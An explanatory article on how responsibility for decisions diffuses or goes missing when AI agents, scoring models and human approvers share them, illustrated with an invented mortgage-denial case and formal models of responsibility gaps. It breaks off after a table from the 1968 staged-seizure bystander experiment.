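# Diffused responsibility and deliberate deniability in layered AI decision systems

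## How AI decisions are split and what responsibility for them means

Diffusion of responsibility is the weakening of each party's responsibility for a decision because others share it. Psychologists associate it with emergencies. John Darley and Bibb Latané staged a seizure in 1968 and found that people are less likely to help when other bystanders are present. Diffusion also occurs in organisations, because many people contribute to most of their decisions, and AI adds more contributors. In finance, medicine, hiring and criminal justice, one decision may now pass through several models, software tools and people. Such a chain is a layered pipeline, and its parts often belong to different organisations.

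Splitting a decision in this way may make people feel less responsible for it. It may also change whom others blame or whom the law can hold liable, and some organisations may split decisions for that reason. Researchers have studied these possibilities with different methods, and they do not always mean the same thing by "responsibility".

### A loan application in a layered pipeline

Banks already divide lending decisions between software and staff. In January 2026 the Canadian bank TD began using its first AI agent on mortgage applications. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task of several steps. According to American Banker's *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions*, the agent reads identity documents, account statements and proof of income, looks for inconsistencies and writes a summary, all in minutes rather than the 15 hours a person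 took. A human credit adjudicator then makes the decision. BCG's *How Retail Banks Can Put Agentic AI to Work* (2026) describes a similar division, in which an agent writes a summary and a conventional model still assesses credit risk. PYMNTS's *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (2026) describes this as a general trend, with agents "moving deeper into the mortgage process".

The following invented loan application has the same structure. A vendor licenses a credit-scoring model to a bank. The model scores an applicant just below the level at which the bank approves loans without further checks, partly because the vendor trained it on few people with short credit histories. The file therefore goes to an AI agent, which gathers the documents. The applicant earns $2,000 every two weeks, or $52,000 a year. The agent treats the pay stub as monthly, records an income of $24,000, and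 calculates that debt payments of $1,300 a month would take up 65% of it. The true figure is 30%, which is below the bank's 40% ceiling, but the agent drafts a denial.

A bank employee reads the one-page summary and approves the draft. This employee is the human approver, the person whose sign-off the bank formally requires before the decision takes effect. A manager has set a target of twenty decisions an hour, which leaves three minutes for a file with a hundred pages of supporting documents.

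| Party | Knows | Controls | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | How it trained the model, and the model's average error rate | The model and its updates | A licence disclaiming responsibility for individual loans |
| Bank's technology team | The agent's instructions and test results | The documents and tools open to the agent | The agent's release into service |
| Human approver | The score, the summary and the draft; the pay stub only after opening the file | Whether to approve, correct or return the draft | The denial |
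| Manager | Decisions per hour and monthly complaint totals | The target and the staffing | The target |

The agent signs nothing, and nobody can fine or dismiss it. Any of the four human parties could have prevented the denial: the vendor with better training data, the technology team with a test on fortnightly pay, the approver by opening the pay stub, or the manager with a looser target. The person who signs the denial was the least involved in producing its figures. The approver's check is also less reliable than it looks on an organisation chart. Patrick Hall of George Washington University, who otherwise praised TD's project, told American Banker that people who verify an AI model's work can get bored and fail to check everything carefully.

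### Feeling responsible, taking the blame, paying and explaining

Felt responsibility is how far a person experiences an outcome as their own doing. Assigned responsibility is how far others blame a person or organisation for the outcome, or hold them answerable for it. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty for it. People often confuse responsibility with liability, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out, and so overlook the aspects of responsibility that don't concern compensation or legal penalties.

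The political scientist Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a regulator, an oversight committee or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, interpret this definition as leaving four things to be specified: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances.

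In the loan example, the wrong might be one mistaken denial or a scoring model that underrates everybody with a short credit history. In the second case, it is unclear whether the bank owes an explanation to the applicant or to the whole group. The accountable party also need not be the one at fault. Cooper and colleagues note that a society may hold someone accountable because they are wealthy, can explain what happened, or hold a senior post. US mortgage law partly works this way. The SAFE Act, which governs the licensing of loan officers, does not require a licence for an AI loan officer, but Finkelstein (2026), in *Wither AI*, reports that regulators still look for a responsible person under other laws.

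These kinds of responsibility can move in opposite directions. Suppose the applicant complains and a newspaper prints the story. The approver, who spent three minutes on the file and trusted the summary, may feel hardly responsible, but readers blame the person whose name is on the letter. The manager may feel terrible about the target, but readers don't know it existed. The bank pays compensation, so it bears full liability even if no employee feels at fault. The approver is also accountable for explaining a score whose workings only the vendor knows, while the vendor owes the applicant no explanation. An experiment that finds a drop in felt responsibility therefore doesn't, by itself, show any change in blame or damages.

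### Many hands and moral disengagement

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the difficulty of finding the responsible person in a large organisation "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson rejected the two usual answers, blaming whoever is at the top of the hierarchy and blaming the organisation collectively. He argued instead for pursuing personal responsibility and examining officials' excuses one at a time.

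Thompson (2017) restates the test in *Designing Responsibility*, where a person is responsible for an outcome insofar as their acts or omissions are a cause of it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. An act is ordinarily a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. All four parties to the loan meet that causal condition, so their responsibility depends on their excuses. The approver will say that the hourly target left them no choice. Thompson would accept only part of this excuse, because officials who claim to have had no choice have usually had a choice between unwelcome options. The approver could either miss the target or skip the pay stub. The target therefore limits what we can fairly blame the approver for, but does not excuse them completely.

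Most people hold moral standards and enforce them on themselves through self-reproach. *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (Bandura, 1999) describes moral disengagement, the ways people keep that self-reproach from operating. They can redescribe their conduct as worthy, play down its effects, devalue and blame the victim, or obscure their own part in the conduct. The last of these is the most relevant to a layered pipeline, and it takes two forms. One is displacement of responsibility, in which people regard their acts as dictated by an authority. The other is diffusion of responsibility, which Bandura traces to group decisions, collective action and the division of labour. Once an organisation has divided work into routine subtasks, people attend to the efficiency of their own task and stop thinking about the morality of the whole. Bandura's example is a prison guard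 who strapped down the legs of condemned men at 126 executions and said that he "wasn't the executioner".

Bandura also separates duty to one's superiors from accountability for the effects of one's actions. A functionary can carry out the duty scrupulously without caring about the effects. For example, a human approver who meets the target every day and keeps neat records may take great pride in the job but accept no blame for its results. A survey question about whether staff "take responsibility for their work" could therefore easily measure their sense of duty instead of their sense of accountability for effects.

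How far this applies to a loan office is uncertain. Bandura's cases are mostly killings, torture and electric shocks, and in the experiments he relies on, people displace responsibility onto an authority who openly accepts it for the harm, which a credit-scoring model does not do. Only experiments with software can settle whether people shift responsibility onto it as readily as onto a commanding officer.

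Helen Nissenbaum brought the problem of many hands to computing in her 1996 essay *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, which Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, revisit for machine learning. The essay named four barriers to accountability. One was many hands, which arises at several levels: nobody in a company oversees every development decision, teams write separate modules, programs depend on other programs, and the hardware may be at fault. The others were treating "bugs" as a fact of nature, blaming the computer, and software companies owning a product while disclaiming liability for it.

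The applicant faces all four barriers. The vendor may have built its model on another company's pre-trained component, adding to the many hands involved. The vendor's licence disclaims liability. The technology team can call the misread pay stub a bug, and the bank can blame "the system". Cooper and colleagues observe that machine learning has made blaming bugs more plausible than it was in 1996, because even a well-made statistical model gets some cases wrong. A vendor that promises 94% accuracy can claim that any given mistake is among the expected 6%. That excuse does not hold for the misread pay stub, since a simple test would have caught it.

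### Four effects on responsibility

When a decision is split, every party may be slightly at fault, with no one's fault in proportion to the harm. If the bank's agent misreads fortnightly pay in ten thousand files, the damage is large, but each approver was inattentive for only a few minutes. Thompson concedes that in oil spills and bank failures, the harm still exceeds the sum of the individual faults after investigators have apportioned blame as far as they can. He proposes also asking who had the knowledge and power to redesign the process and failed to do so. That question shifts attention from the approver to the manager and the technology team.

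A second possibility is a responsibility gap, a harmful outcome for which no party meets the conditions for being responsible. There would be one here if the team had tested the agent well, the approver had no access to the pay stub, the target was reasonable, and nobody could have foreseen the error. Philosophers disagree about how often such gaps occur. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) argue that others have declared them too quickly.

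Writers on AI agents tend to think responsibility gaps are spreading. Medsker and Virmani argue in *The accountability vacuum* (2026) that the search for fault assumes human agents, decisions made in sequence and causes an investigator can understand, and that AI agents violate all three assumptions. The loan pipeline violates only some of them, since its steps run in order and leave documents. Medsker and Virmani also insist that whatever an agent "decides" traces back to permissions, training and deployment that people chose, and that companies use the word "autonomous" to draw attention away from those choices. If that is right, the responsible people usually exist but are hard to find. A duty to keep records would help identify them, though it would not help in cases where nobody is responsible.

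Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. The approver is the most likely to be in this position. The AIhub article by Medsker and Virmani adds that such people also prevent most failures by making corrections that go unnoticed, and the AI gets the credit. An approver might catch forty misread pay stubs in a month without anyone noticing, then be blamed for missing the forty-first. Blame may also go to the software, which cannot bear it, and Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting.

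Finally, responsibility may remain undivided when several parties contribute to a decision. It is not a fixed quantity, so adding contributors does not automatically reduce anyone's responsibility. An approver's responsibility depends on what the approver knew, did and could have done. Thompson makes a related argument against the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have". If the excuse works for one official, it works for all the others, and then no one is responsible for something that people plainly did. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been present.

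His example from finance is the credit rating agencies before the financial crisis of 2007. Lenders, underwriters, investors and regulators all had a part in the collapse, but the agencies gave their highest rating to risky mortgage securities that some of their own analysts knew were nearly worthless. This business brought Moody's almost half its revenue in the year before the crash. The fact that others were also at fault does not reduce what the agencies' executives knew or could have done.

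### Deliberate deniability and the ordinary reasons for splitting

Deliberate deniability means arranging a decision so that those who want or benefit from it can credibly deny having made it or known of it. Bandura describes how authorities in governments and companies avoid the obvious questions, give approval through hints, and keep themselves "intentionally uninformed". When the harm becomes known, they call it an isolated incident or blame overzealous subordinates. In a related practice called agency laundering, people obscure who is morally responsible for an action by leaving it to a technology or process.

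Most decisions are split for more ordinary reasons. In McKinsey's interview *The future is agentic*, Marcus Chromik of Deutsche Bank says that using AI agents to draft credit analyses gives clients a faster answer and makes credit officers more productive. A bank may buy a vendor's score because the vendor knows more about defaults. Splitting can also improve safety. After the Gulf of Mexico oil spill of 2010, the US government broke up the agency that had both promoted offshore drilling and regulated it. Thompson approves, though he sees the irony of addressing the problem of many hands by adding more. In his view, the extra hands help if oversight is their only task and they have no interest that conflicts with it. A human approver with an hourly target has such a conflict.

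Responsibility can also be lost without anyone intending it, leaving an organisation in the condition Bandura describes. Slaw's *AI and the Diffusion of Responsibility*, a 2026 column on a Canadian legal site, reports that when asked who is responsible for AI risk, senior managers, lawyers and executives give answers such as "We have a committee", "IT says it's fine" and "We trust our people to use it responsibly." The columnist found the speakers thoughtful and well-intentioned, but also found that in many organisations no one clearly owned the risk. The column draws on one person's conversations, so it provides little evidence of how common the pattern is.

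The organisation chart therefore reveals little about motive, since the loan pipeline would look the same on paper whether the manager wanted quick decisions or wanted not to know about bad ones. The manager's conduct is better evidence. A manager who cancels the monthly error report because "it only creates a record", or who turns down a vendor's offer to explain its scores, is choosing not to know. Thompson allows ignorance as an excuse only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. He adds that an executive can be responsible without having foreseen the particular mistake if mistakes of that kind were probable, as they are when staff have strong incentives to finish fast. The manager who set three minutes a file would struggle to use that excuse, even with good motives. A bad motive is not needed to defeat the excuse, but motive affects how badly we should think of the manager, and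 perhaps the penalty.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A formal model represents a decision as a set of parties and the actions they can take. Researchers can use it to prove whether an arrangement leaves anyone responsible under a stated definition of responsibility. The proof is only as useful as that definition, and it doesn't show how actual approvers feel.

Laboratory experiments on people can establish cause, because the experimenter decides who shares a decision and who makes it alone. They are the best source on how responsible people feel and how much onlookers blame them. But participants rarely risk losing a job, and none of them has a full day's files to review. Experiments on teams of AI agents can show whether errors go uncaught when several agents share a task and each leaves the checking to another. This matters a good deal to the applicant, but it is not evidence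 about what bank employees experience.

Evidence of motive has to come from institutional records such as memos, testimony and official inquiries. These records are biased, since people who want deniability try not to leave evidence. Bandura thought it naive to expect written authorisations, and warned that investigators hoping for clear proof of wrongdoing find "foggy nonresponsibility" instead. A missing memo is therefore weak evidence of innocence, but unclear responsibility is also weak evidence of guilt, because ordinary disorganisation produces it too.

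Interviews, complaint files and system logs from deployed AI show what approvers do when they have real targets to meet. This evidence seldom includes a comparison, such as the same bank handling the same applications without splitting the decision, and staff who describe their own part in a bad decision have reasons to understate it. Statutes and court rulings settle who must pay and who must explain. A law that makes the bank liable for the wrong denial may get the applicant compensation, but the approver may still not open the pay stub.

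## Models of who is responsible when several parties must act

The rule that combines several parties' choices can determine whether any of them is responsible for the result. Computer scientists who study such rules mostly start from the principle in moral philosophy that a person is responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses a strict reading of this principle, in which a party has counterfactual responsibility for a bad outcome if it had an action that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did.

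### Two factories and a plea for clemency

Two factories on a river both pollute it, and the fish die. The fish would have lived if either factory had held back, so both are counterfactually responsible. In this field, "diffusion of responsibility" means any outcome that two or more parties could each have prevented. Diffusion doesn't reduce either factory's responsibility, but Jiang and Naumov still consider it undesirable because each factory may pollute and blame the other.

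Their second case is clemency in many US states, where a condemned prisoner escapes execution only if a clemency board and the governor both support the petition. Suppose both refuse, and a DNA test later shows that the prisoner was innocent. Neither could have guaranteed mercy alone, because the other might still have refused. Neither is therefore counterfactually responsible, so there is a responsibility gap.

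A loan decision can follow either pattern, depending on who can deny the loan. In the table below, the scoring model represents the people who built it and set its cut-off. Jiang and Naumov likewise suggest that, for now, responsibility for an artificial agent's actions should pass to its owners and manufacturers.

| Rule | What happens | Who could have guaranteed approval |
|---|---|---|
| The bank denies only if model and approver both deny | Both deny | Both |
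| Either can deny, and the model goes first | The model denies | Neither |
| Either can deny, and the model goes first | The model approves, then the approver denies | The approver |
| The approver decides and the model only advises | Both favour denial | The approver |

The first rule works like the factories example and the second like the clemency petition. Once the model has denied the loan, the approver cannot reverse the denial. The model's builders could not have guaranteed approval either, because the approver might have denied the loan afterwards.

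It is odd to excuse the builders, who set the cut-off too high, only because somebody else might have made the same mistake later. Harry Frankfurt, whose 1969 article gave the principle its usual wording, was arguing against it with cases of this kind. He described people who chose to do wrong when a hidden backup would have forced the same result, and he thought they were responsible even though they could not have avoided it. Jiang and Naumov mention another standard, "seeing to it", which makes a party responsible if its action guaranteed the outcome. By that standard, the board and the governor are both responsible for the execution, and the model's builders are responsible for the denial.

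Counterfactual responsibility can also fall on someone who did nothing wrong. Naumov's uncle braked for a yellow light, as a careful driver should, and a lorry too heavy to stop hit his car from behind. Only the uncle could have guaranteed no collision, by driving on, so only he is counterfactually responsible. The definition identifies who had the power to prevent a harm, whether or not they ought to have used it.

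### How the order of steps matters

Parties who act one after another can respond to earlier choices, which changes what each can guarantee. Jiang and Naumov illustrate this with a dance team of one woman, Ann, and two men, Bob and Charles. Each dancer owns a red, a white and a blue costume, and the rules require Ann to wear the same colour as at least one of the men. If they choose at the same time and all pick different colours, the judges disqualify the team, but nobody is counterfactually responsible because no dancer could have guaranteed a match.

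If Ann chooses first, then Bob, then Charles, both Bob and Charles can copy Ann's colour, so both are responsible for a mismatch. This order closes the responsibility gap but diffuses responsibility between the two. If Bob and Charles choose before Ann, only Ann can guarantee a match, and she alone is responsible. She is like a human approver who acts last and can repair whatever came before.

Changing the order in which the parties act does not always help. In practice the clemency board votes first and the governor cannot overrule a refusal, so the gap remains. It also remains if the governor goes first. No order can remove diffusion that already exists when the parties act simultaneously, because a factory that could save the fish without knowing the other's choice can still do so when the choices come in sequence.

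### Elected dictatorships

In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) prove that any procedure that avoids diffusion, meaning more than one party being responsible for the same outcome, must be an "elected dictatorship". In an elected dictatorship, every possible course of the decision reaches a point where some party is a "dictator", able to force any of the possible outcomes whatever the others do. If there are only two parties, one of them must be a dictator from the start. The theorem covers decisions made in consecutive steps by parties who can see all the earlier steps, and Naumov and Tao count responsibility for good outcomes as well as bad ones. A bank that wants exactly one party to be responsible for every result of such a pipeline would therefore have to give some party this control at some point in every decision.

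To find out who can force what, one works backwards from the end. Take the rule under which either the scoring model or the approver can deny, with the model going first:

1. If the file reaches the approver, the approver can force approval or denial.
2. One step earlier, the model can force denial. It can't force approval, because the approver might deny.
3. At that earlier step the approver can force denial too, since a denial by the model gives the same result. The approver can't force approval, because the model might deny before the file arrives.

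So if the model denies a loan, nobody is responsible. But if both parties approve it, each could have prevented the approval, so both are responsible. The same rule leaves a responsibility gap when the bank turns down a good borrower and diffuses responsibility when it lends to someone who cannot repay.

The proof uses a similar observation. Suppose an early party could rule out an outcome but doesn't, and a later party then picks that outcome when it could have picked another. Both could have prevented it. A procedure avoids such cases only if early choices never rule anything out, so that whoever decides last can choose any outcome. With a scoring model and one approver, the bank would have to make either the model's output or the approver's review purely advisory.

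Diffusion of responsibility can still occur under an elected dictatorship. In Naumov and Tao's simplified version of the US Constitution, Congress is a dictator because it can reject a bill or pass one by overriding a veto. If the President vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure because each could have made it law.

*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025), a companion paper by the same two researchers, proves a related condition for gaps. It allows several parties to act at once within a step but restricts the decision to yes or no. If everyone knows what happened in earlier steps, such a procedure has no gap if and only if it is an elected dictatorship. In one example, a university dean can settle a question alone or pass it to a committee of three, which votes by secret ballot. No committee member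 can guarantee the result, so none of them is individually responsible. The dean is responsible whatever the committee decides, because the dean could have chosen either answer at the start.

Naumov and Tao remark that administrators often delegate unpopular decisions in this way. A bank manager who could decide any application personally but sends them all through the pipeline is in the dean's position. By the counterfactual standard, delegation doesn't relieve the manager of any responsibility. If it still protects the manager's reputation, that is because other people judge by a different standard or don't know that the manager could have decided.

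The companion result fails once there is a third outcome. Suppose the bank can approve, deny or ask for more documents, and the AI agent offers the approver two of the three. The approver could always have avoided the outcome by picking the other option offered, so there is never a responsibility gap. But nobody is a dictator, because the approver can't choose the option the agent left out and the agent can't make the final choice. A pipeline that lets staff ask for documents may therefore leave someone responsible without giving anyone full control.

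Naumov and Tao hold a party responsible only if it knew which action would have prevented the outcome. In their example, Alice holds a long straw and a short one, and Bob picks. Bob could have changed the result by picking the other straw, but he didn't know which straw was which, so it seems unfair to hold him responsible. An approver who sees only the one-page summary is like Bob, because the summary looks the same whether or not the agent read the pay stub correctly. An approver with time to open the pay stub can check it and then decide, which works in either case. Under the knowledge requirement, the approver's responsibility therefore depends on whether the hourly target leaves time to check.

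### Checking a pipeline for gaps

Jiang and Naumov also studied how hard it is to check a given pipeline. They assume that each party acts once, in a fixed order, and that a logical formula describes which combinations of choices are acceptable. To confirm that there is no gap, the checker must show that for every bad combination, some party had an action that would have prevented a bad outcome under every possible later choice. This alternation of "every", "some" and "every" puts the problem in the complexity class Π₃, and they proved that it is Π₃-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in that class. Checking for diffusion needs one alternation fewer and is complete for the easier class Π₂. Checking for both at once is also Π₂-complete, which surprised them.

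Nobody knows a fast general method for problems in either class. This hardly matters for the loan, where four parties with one yes-or-no choice each produce 16 combinations, which a compliance officer could list on one page. Even 20 parties produce only about a million, which a computer can search easily, but 100 parties produce about 10³⁰. The results also concern the worst case, and many large pipelines may have a simple structure that makes them easy to check. In practice, the results matter for banks that let many agents and business rules interact, because inspecting the finished design may not show whether someone is always responsible. Such a bank would do better to build the pipeline from parts whose lines of responsibility it already understands.

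### Degrees of responsibility

Counterfactual responsibility is all or nothing, but *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) proposes a scale from 0 to 1. A party's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that party's choice alone. A party that did not contribute to causing the outcome has degree 0.

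The main example is an election. In a vote of 6 to 5, any one of the six winning voters could have reversed the result by switching sides. No other vote has to change first, so k is 0 and each of the six has degree 1. In a vote of 11 to 0, five others would have to switch before one voter's switch could reverse the result, so k is 5 and each voter has degree 1/6. In a vote of 7 to 4, only one other winning voter would have to switch first, so k is 1 and each of the seven has degree 1/2.

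The degrees need not add up to 1. In the 6 to 5 vote they add up to 6, which fits the view that responsibility is not a fixed quantity for people to divide. Adding parties can still lower each party's degree, depending on how the bank connects them. If three separate screens can each deny a loan and all three do, two would have to change before the third mattered, so each has degree 1/3. Every further screen that also denies the loan lowers that degree. If three checkers can each stop a wrongful denial alone and none does, each has degree 1, and adding more checkers who also fail to stop it does not change that.

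This scale partly fills the clemency gap. If the board and the governor both refuse, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because the outcome would depend on either one if the other changed position. Anyone who concludes that nobody is responsible for the execution is therefore using the stricter definition.

The result also depends on how the analyst describes the events. Chockler and Halpern consider two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it a moment before Billy's would have. A description that records only who threw gives each child a degree of responsibility of 1/2. One that also records whose rock hit gives Billy 0 and Suzy as much as 1, depending on which hypothetical changes the analyst allows. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, accepts that there may be no single right description and sees this as an advantage, because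 people can then argue about which description fits the world better. He notes that an analyst who leaves smoking out of a model of lung cancer can never find that smoking caused it. Similarly, a bank whose incident report lists the scoring model, the agent and the approver, but omits the hourly target, can never find the manager responsible.

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, as the degree of responsibility a party should have expected given what it knew beforehand. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds a live bullet, but no marksman knows whose. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Courts often care more about what someone should have known than about what they did know, so a doctor unaware of a drug's well-documented dangers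 may still deserve a high degree of blame. The measures leave out intentions, as Chockler and Halpern acknowledge, so they cannot distinguish a bank that wanted deniability from one that wanted speed.

### When decisions arrive faster than anyone can check them

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, argue that a large enough workload can make an approver's power to refuse meaningless, even if the rules granting it stay the same. They write about software companies where AI agents produce code, automated tests check parts of it, and a person approves the release. They use "responsibility vacuum" to mean a decision that takes effect even though nobody had both the authority to approve it and the capacity to understand it in the time available.

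Let G be the number of decisions that need approval each day, and H the number that the approver can properly check. While G is no larger than H, the approver can understand each decision. Once G exceeds H by some factor τ, Romanchuk and Bondar argue, the time per decision falls below the minimum for understanding it, and approval becomes a "ritual review". The approver still signs, but the signature no longer depends on what they understand. They present this as an abrupt change instead of a gradual decline. Their argument assumes five conditions:

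- agents can produce more decisions than any fixed staff can check;
- each decision needs a formal human sign-off;
- nobody is responsible for decisions in batches;
- the organisation rewards speed over careful checking;
- authority attaches to each decision separately.

Suppose the bank's pipeline sends one approver 2,000 draft denials in an eight-hour day, which leaves 14.4 seconds for each. Nobody can compare a pay stub with a summary and recalculate a debt ratio in that time, so most of the signatures must be ritual. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the approver can do 48 in a day, so G is about 42 times H and the bank would need 42 approvers to check every file.

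Romanchuk and Bondar argue that adding automated checks makes matters worse. Each check gives the approver another green tick, which is quicker to read than the evidence behind it. Approvers come to rely on the ticks and gradually lose the habit of opening files, which lowers H. This is plausible, but it concerns responsibility more than harm. An automatic test for fortnightly pay would save the applicant from the wrong denial even if it led the approver to open fewer files.

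The weakest part of the argument is the threshold. Romanchuk and Bondar never measure τ and say they don't need to, because for any fixed H some G is large enough to exceed it. That is true, but a bank can't tell from this whether it has reached that point. At 14.4 seconds a file, the answer is obvious. At the manager's original target of twenty an hour, the approver signs 160 files a day, so G is a little over three times H. Whether reviews at that speed are ritual or merely hurried depends entirely on τ. Their schematic examples include no data, so only recorded approval times from real offices could locate the threshold.

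They also don't establish that the change is abrupt. An approver short of time could skim the easy files and spend ten minutes on the doubtful ones, and the quality of checking would then decline gradually. The bank could also give one employee the whole day to check 48 files at random. If the agent had misread the income in 5% of files, the chance of finding at least one error would be about 91%. That wouldn't protect every applicant, but it would probably reveal the fault the same day, before the bank sent the letters.

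The first condition fits lending less well than software. Agents can generate code changes almost without limit, but a bank receives only as many applications as people submit. If one approver is assigned 2,000 files, somebody decided not to hire the other 41 approvers needed to review them. That person had authority over staffing and could calculate that one approver would not be able to read every file. Romanchuk and Bondar find a responsibility vacuum because they look for someone who understood the individual denial, but it is easy to identify a manager who understood that nobody would read it.

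Romanchuk and Bondar propose three remedies. An organisation can slow the pipeline until people can keep up, make someone responsible for whole batches or for the system, or let the software decide openly and accept liability for the results. The manager is the obvious person to answer for the batches. Romanchuk and Bondar limit their argument to decisions that are irreversible or have serious consequences if wrong, and a denial that the bank will promptly reconsider on request is a borderline case.

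Speed can also defeat oversight when an autonomous system acts before any person can intervene, which Medsker and Virmani's AIhub article calls "execution velocity." The loan pipeline doesn't have this problem, since nothing takes effect without a signature. The approver has 2,000 chances a day to intervene but doesn't have enough time to use them.

### Whether AI creates responsibility gaps

Philosophers have argued about responsibility gaps since Andreas Matthias applied the term to learning machines in 2004. The maker or operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for what it does, because they can predict and control it. But a machine that keeps learning while in use may behave in ways that nobody could have predicted or controlled. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to hold the maker or operator responsible for that behaviour. This leaves nobody responsible, because the machine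 can't be either.

Naumov and Tao's companion paper distinguishes this kind of gap from the one they study, which comes from how a procedure combines people's choices. The clemency case has a gap without any AI, while a learning system that decided loans entirely on its own could create Matthias's gap without any committee or chain of approval. A layered pipeline may contain either or both, so closing one does not necessarily close the other.

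The usual reply to Matthias is that developers and deployers are responsible for the kinds of error they could foresee, much as Thompson argues that executives are. Anyone who builds an agent to read pay stubs can expect it to misread some, and can test it on weekly, fortnightly and monthly ones. The Cambridge chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues that autonomous AI does not cause a responsibility gap. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* attributes ethical failures in AI to human design choices and accountability arrangements, even where opacity and limited control make responsibility harder to assign.

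This reply works well for the misread pay stub, but less well for an error that careful testing would have missed. Suppose the vendor, the technology team and the manager all took reasonable care, and the agent failed in a way no one had seen before. They knowingly accepted some risk of error, but accepting a reasonable risk is different from being at fault for the harm, as with a doctor who prescribes a well-tested drug that has an unknown side effect. Some people would call the result a responsibility gap and others an accident. If it is an accident, the bank may still owe the applicant a correction and an apology, even though nobody deserves blame.

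Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2025), takes nearly the opposite view from Matthias. He notes that worries about responsibility gaps rest on the claim that when AI causes harm, people lack the control and knowledge that moral responsibility requires. He argues that many agents are in fact responsible for such harm, and that the real challenge is dealing with this "abundance". The loan pipeline as first described fits Kiener's account better than Matthias's, since four parties could each have prevented the denial, but this leaves the applicant facing four parties who can each say the other three are responsible.

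The parties usually had control in the weak sense that they could have prevented the harm. The vendor could have withheld the scoring model, and the bank could have kept the agent out of its lending. Much of the dispute is therefore about what they knew and how much knowledge responsibility requires. It is also partly about whether AI adds anything new. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the supposed AI responsibility gap reduces to the problem of many hands and to questions about collective agency. This is persuasive for a chain of firms and employees, where responsibility would be about as hard to assign if a tired clerk had misread the pay stub, but less so for a single system whose behaviour surprises even its only developer.

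*Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, an earlier article by Kiener, grants for the sake of argument that some AI systems create responsibility gaps, and examines whether certain people could fill them by taking responsibility for the harm simply through a speech act. A human approver's signature looks like such an act. But if any signature were enough, a bank could fill every gap by having its most junior employee sign a file every 14.4 seconds, when a signature from the manager who set that pace would be more convincing.

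Management advice faces a similar choice. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) reports that 72% of a panel of 29 experts convened by MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG agreed that governance "that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail". The accompanying recommendations included both naming a human accountable for every decision and governing the whole system so that responsibility stays shared. SmarterArticles points out that these two recommendations are in tension, and that naming a person is much easier than building a working system of shared responsibility. Naumov and Tao's theorems help explain the tension. A named person is solely responsible, in the counterfactual sense, only if they control the outcome, and the bank can name someone without giving them the power that should go with the role.

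Matthias and Kiener both look back from a harm to the people behind it. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes three dimensions of responsibility: authorship of an action and liability for it, a duty of care for a task or area, and an obligation to justify one's conduct with good reasons. She finds that the debate about AI concentrates on the first and, to some extent, the third. The duty of care matters to the next applicant because, even if nobody deserves blame for the first misread pay stub, someone at the bank can have the job of making sure the agent doesn't repeat the error.

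### The responsibility cascade

A conceptual framework published in *Digital Society* in 2026 describes a "responsibility cascade", which SmarterArticles summarises as moral responsibility draining away across the steps of an agentic workflow, in which models and tools pass work to one another. On Chockler and Halpern's scale, however, adding steps does not by itself reduce responsibility. If every step was necessary for the wrongful denial, every party has a degree of responsibility of 1 in a chain of any length.

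Their measure of blame can explain how responsibility might seem to disappear. Suppose the technology team knows that the agent sometimes misreads fortnightly pay, but believes that the approver catches nine misreadings in ten. The team expects one misreading in ten to become a wrongful denial, so its degree of blame for each misreading is 0.1. The approver believes that the agent gets 98 drafts in 100 right, so the approver's degree of blame for signing any one draft is 0.02. Both figures are low because each party trusts the other's work. If the approver in fact never opens a pay stub, every such misreading on a draft denial goes through, and each party has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the result.

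Experiments are needed to show whether real people, or teams of AI agents, rely on one another in this way. In the example, the low figures come from mistaken beliefs that the two parties could have corrected. The approver could have asked for the agent's test results, and the technology team could have found out how many files the approver had to sign in an hour.

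## Experiments on how responsible people feel when they share a decision

Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied whether people leave a task to others who could also do it. The earliest experiments recorded only whether people acted. Later ones also measured how much control or responsibility people felt, which is more relevant to the human approver.

### The staged seizure and its limits

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) had New York University students discuss college life over an intercom, each alone in a room. They heard a recording of a supposed fellow student who mentioned being prone to seizures and later began to choke and beg for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so a listener could not find out what anyone else was doing. The main comparison involved 52 women, who believed either that they alone could hear the seizure or that one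 or four others could hear it too.

| Other listeners | Reported the seizure before the victim's voice cut out | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% (11 of 13) | 52 seconds |
| One | 62% (16 of 26) | 93 seconds |
| Four | 31% (4 of 13) | 166 seconds |

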